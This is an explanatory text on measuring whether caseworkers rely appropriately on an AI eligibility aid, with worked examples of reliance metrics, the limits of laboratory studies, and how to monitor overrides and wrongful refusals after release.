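Suppose an office's test produces 400 yes-or-no decisions. The aid is right on 320 of them and wrong on 80.

| Caseworkers' first answer | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong | 120 | 30 |

Before seeing the advice, the caseworkers are right on 250 of the 400 cases, or 62.5%. After seeing it, they correct 90 of their 120 errors on cases where the aid is right, but abandon 20 of their 50 right answers on cases where it is wrong. If they never change an answer that the aid agrees with, they finish with 250 + 90 − 20 = 320 right answers, or 80%, which is no better than the aid alone.

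The office then tests a redesign that makes caseworkers look at the file again before they change an answer.

| | Before advice | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | – | 90 | 75 |
| Right answers abandoned | – | 20 | 8 |
| Right final answers | 250 | 320 | 317 |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 80% | 79.25% |
| Agreement with the aid | 57.5% | 85% | 78.25% |

The redesign saves 12 right answers but leaves 15 more errors uncorrected. The difference in accuracy is less than one point, which could easily be chance in a test of this size. The choice between the two designs depends on how the errors affect applicants.

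Suppose the 12 correct answers saved by the redesign would all have become wrongful refusals, and the 15 errors left uncorrected are all wrongful grants. The redesign is then better if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful grant. If an office considers wrongful refusals four times as bad, and counts four penalty points for each refusal and one for each grant, the redesign avoids 48 points and adds 15. The grant agency considers wrongful grants four times as bad, so the redesign would avoid 12 points and add 60, and the first design is better for it. If the error types were swapped, both choices would be reversed. The office therefore has to count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately.

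The rate of agreement with the aid isn't enough to make the choice, because it includes cases where users accept a right verdict, accept a wrong one, or had already reached the same answer alone. In this example, the caseworkers could also have reached 85% agreement by correcting 110 errors and abandoning no right answers, for an accuracy of 90%, or by correcting 60 errors and abandoning all 50 right answers, for an accuracy of 65%.

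At a minimum, the office should calculate separately how often users agree with right advice and with wrong advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that community health workers followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers in clear-cut scenarios, but also 58.7% of its incorrect ones.

### Measures of reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. The most common measure, used in 16 of the experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision. The table applies other common measures to the 400 cases.

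| Measure | What it counts | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the aid's, out of all answers | 340 of 400 (85%) | 313 of 400 (78%) |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the aid's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 110 of 170 (65%) | 83 of 170 (49%) |
| Over-reliance, broad definition | Wrong final answers, out of the cases where the aid was wrong | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 38 of 80 (47.5%) |
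| Under-reliance | Wrong final answers, out of the cases where the aid was right | 30 of 320 (9%) | 45 of 320 (14%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Errors corrected, out of those where the aid was right | 90 of 120 (75%) | 75 of 120 (62.5%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept, out of those where the aid was wrong | 30 of 50 (60%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |

The switch fraction excludes cases where the caseworker and the aid already agreed, but like the agreement fraction, it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do, which makes them the most informative pair here, but they require a first answer and exclude the 230 cases of initial agreement. Relative self-reliance is also calculated from only 50 cases, so a small test may give an unreliable figure.

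Researchers disagree about how to classify the 30 cases where the caseworker and the aid were both wrong from the start, though the applicant gets the same wrong decision regardless. Raees and Papangelis describe three approaches. The traditional view uses the broad definition of over-reliance, which includes these cases, while the appropriateness view uses the stricter one, which leaves them out. The dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helps or harms, gives them a separate name, "detrimental reliance".

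These differences in definition can change the reported result enormously. Raees and Papangelis use the broad definition in their main text, which gives 62.5% for the first design. The formula in their appendix divides the 20 abandoned answers by all 170 disagreements, which gives 11.8%. Under the stricter definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, the natural denominator is the 50 cases where the caseworker started right and the aid was wrong, which gives 40%. Rosbach and colleagues report automation bias as a share of all assessments, 7% in their study, and that method would give 5% here. A buyer should ask a seller for the counts behind any percentage.

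If the answer is an amount, researchers often use the weight of advice. Rosbach and colleagues give the formula, where I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

If a caseworker first estimates a monthly benefit of $200, the aid shows $300 and she settles on $250, her weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the aid's figure. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides cases where people moved away from the advice or beyond it. The weight also doesn't show whether she was right to move towards $300.

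Trust ratings cannot replace tests of how people use the system. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Chatbots are harder to test because a conversation may contain no single answer to accept or reject. The mother might believe a chatbot's figure for the income limit but not its conclusion that she is ineligible. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests also recording whether people open sources and ask follow-up questions, and checking later whether they achieved what they wanted. The useful measure for her would be whether she applied for and received the benefit she was entitled to.

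### What laboratory results miss

Most experiments on reliance test people unlike the caseworker. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). Almost half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. A developer may learn something from such experiments about the mother at home, but even her situation differs, because she would be deciding about her own food rather than a stranger's loan.

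A participant's mistake in a study has no real consequences for anyone. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies with crowd workers. Of the 88 that described the payment, 47 offered both a basic payment and a bonus, such as $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts. A bonus may encourage effort, but it doesn't reproduce a caseworker's concern for a family or fear of a complaint. Real consequences could make her check the aid's advice more carefully, or follow it because that seems safer for her.

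Aids used in experiments also make many errors, because researchers need enough of them to study. In the 400-case test, one verdict in five is wrong. If the real aid is wrong on 2% of files, a caseworker who handles 40 a day will see an error on most days but may never recognise it.

Frequent errors can make people less willing to use an AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 online participants ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The experiment did not measure whether people noticed the AI's mistakes.

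People may also overlook errors because they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people sorting items missed a larger share of the targets when targets were less common. In one study, they missed more than half when only 10% of the items were targets, and combining more people's judgements then raised the miss rate. They were labelling items rather than checking an aid, but the results suggest that a second reviewer may not solve the problem if both reviewers expect every file to be fine.

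An office can add a longer test with a realistic error rate, but at 2% the test would need 4,000 decisions to include 80 errors. A shorter alternative is to compare designs using frequent errors, and then assume that staff will catch a smaller share of them in real work.

Short exposure is another limitation. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used 400 participants to test ways to improve reliance on language models, but each person answered only two questions. That is too few to show whether people learn where a model fails or stop reading its warnings.

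A pilot can show how use changes over time. The developer of the chatbot that inspired the caseworker experiment gave it to 61 caseworkers in six organisations for 14 weeks. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports that about 65% of them used it, sending 14 questions each on average, and that use declined over time and varied between sites. The experiment could not have measured this, because its suggestions appeared automatically. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions, which were easier for the real chatbot. Gosciak and colleagues found that the chatbot answered 85% of a sample of 89 questions correctly in that form and 76% when they were open-ended.

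### Monitoring after release

After release, the office no longer knows the right answer to every case, and caseworkers' habits may change. It can introduce the aid at some sites before others, so that it can still compare caseworkers who have the aid with those who don't. It should also record the aid's verdict, the caseworker's decision and the final outcome separately.

Override rates need to be compared with an independent estimate of the aid's errors. For example, experienced staff could decide a random sample of files from scratch, and the office could use the results to estimate how many of the month's "not eligible" verdicts were wrong.

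| Applicants | "Not eligible" verdicts | Overrides | Estimated wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 400 | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Self-employed | 200 | 8 (4%) | 40 (20%) |

The caseworkers override the aid less often for the self-employed, although it is wrong about them twice as often. Even if all eight overrides are right, about 32 wrongful refusals remain. The figures for employees look better because the 40 overrides match the 40 errors, but the caseworkers may have overridden 40 correct verdicts and left the wrong ones in place. The office has to check a sample of the overrides to find out.

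Testing should also compare individual caseworkers who receive similar files. If one overrides 1% of verdicts and another 15%, the first may be accepting verdicts without checking them, or the second may distrust the aid, distrust a certain kind of applicant, or know the rules better. Setting a target override rate would encourage both to meet it without looking at the files.

Refusals that the office later reverses show some of its mistakes. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal, and 20 win. The office has reversed 40% of the appealed refusals but 2% of all refusals, and neither figure measures how many of the 950 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong.

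The office can estimate how many people were wrongly refused but never appealed by reviewing a random 200 of the 950 who didn't appeal. If 20 of those 200 refusals were wrong, about 95 of the 950 probably were, with a margin of error of roughly 40 either way. Adding the 20 successful appeals gives about 115 wrongful refusals, almost six times the number found through appeals.

Reviewers should phone some of these people, because the file may be missing a fact that would have changed the decision. If the mother lost her job but no letter reached the office, the decision to refuse her will look correct on paper. When the office can't reach someone, it should record the outcome as unknown instead of counting the refusal as correct. To find people who never applied because of a chatbot's answer, the chatbot's operator could ask users for permission to contact them a month later.

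The office should track how long referred cases have been open. If it refers 100 cases and decides 60 of them in an average of ten days, it can report a ten-day wait while the other 40 have been open for three months. It should publish the share still undecided after 30, 60 and 90 days, with separate figures for groups such as the self-employed.

Several signs suggest that human review has become a formality:

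- The override rate stays the same when the aid gets worse, for instance after a change in the rules.
- Reviewers spend as long on a one-page file as on a complicated one.
- They decide cases without opening the documents.
- Their written reasons repeat the aid's wording.
- Almost all corrections come from appeals, and hardly any from the office's own staff.

None of these signs proves that reviewers are over-relying on the aid. A reviewer might have read the documents on paper, or the aid's wording might be accurate. The office can test for over-reliance by occasionally adding practice files with verdicts it knows are wrong to the normal workload, after telling staff that it does so. If reviewers catch only 5 of 20 wrong verdicts, the office should first check whether they had enough time and the original documents.
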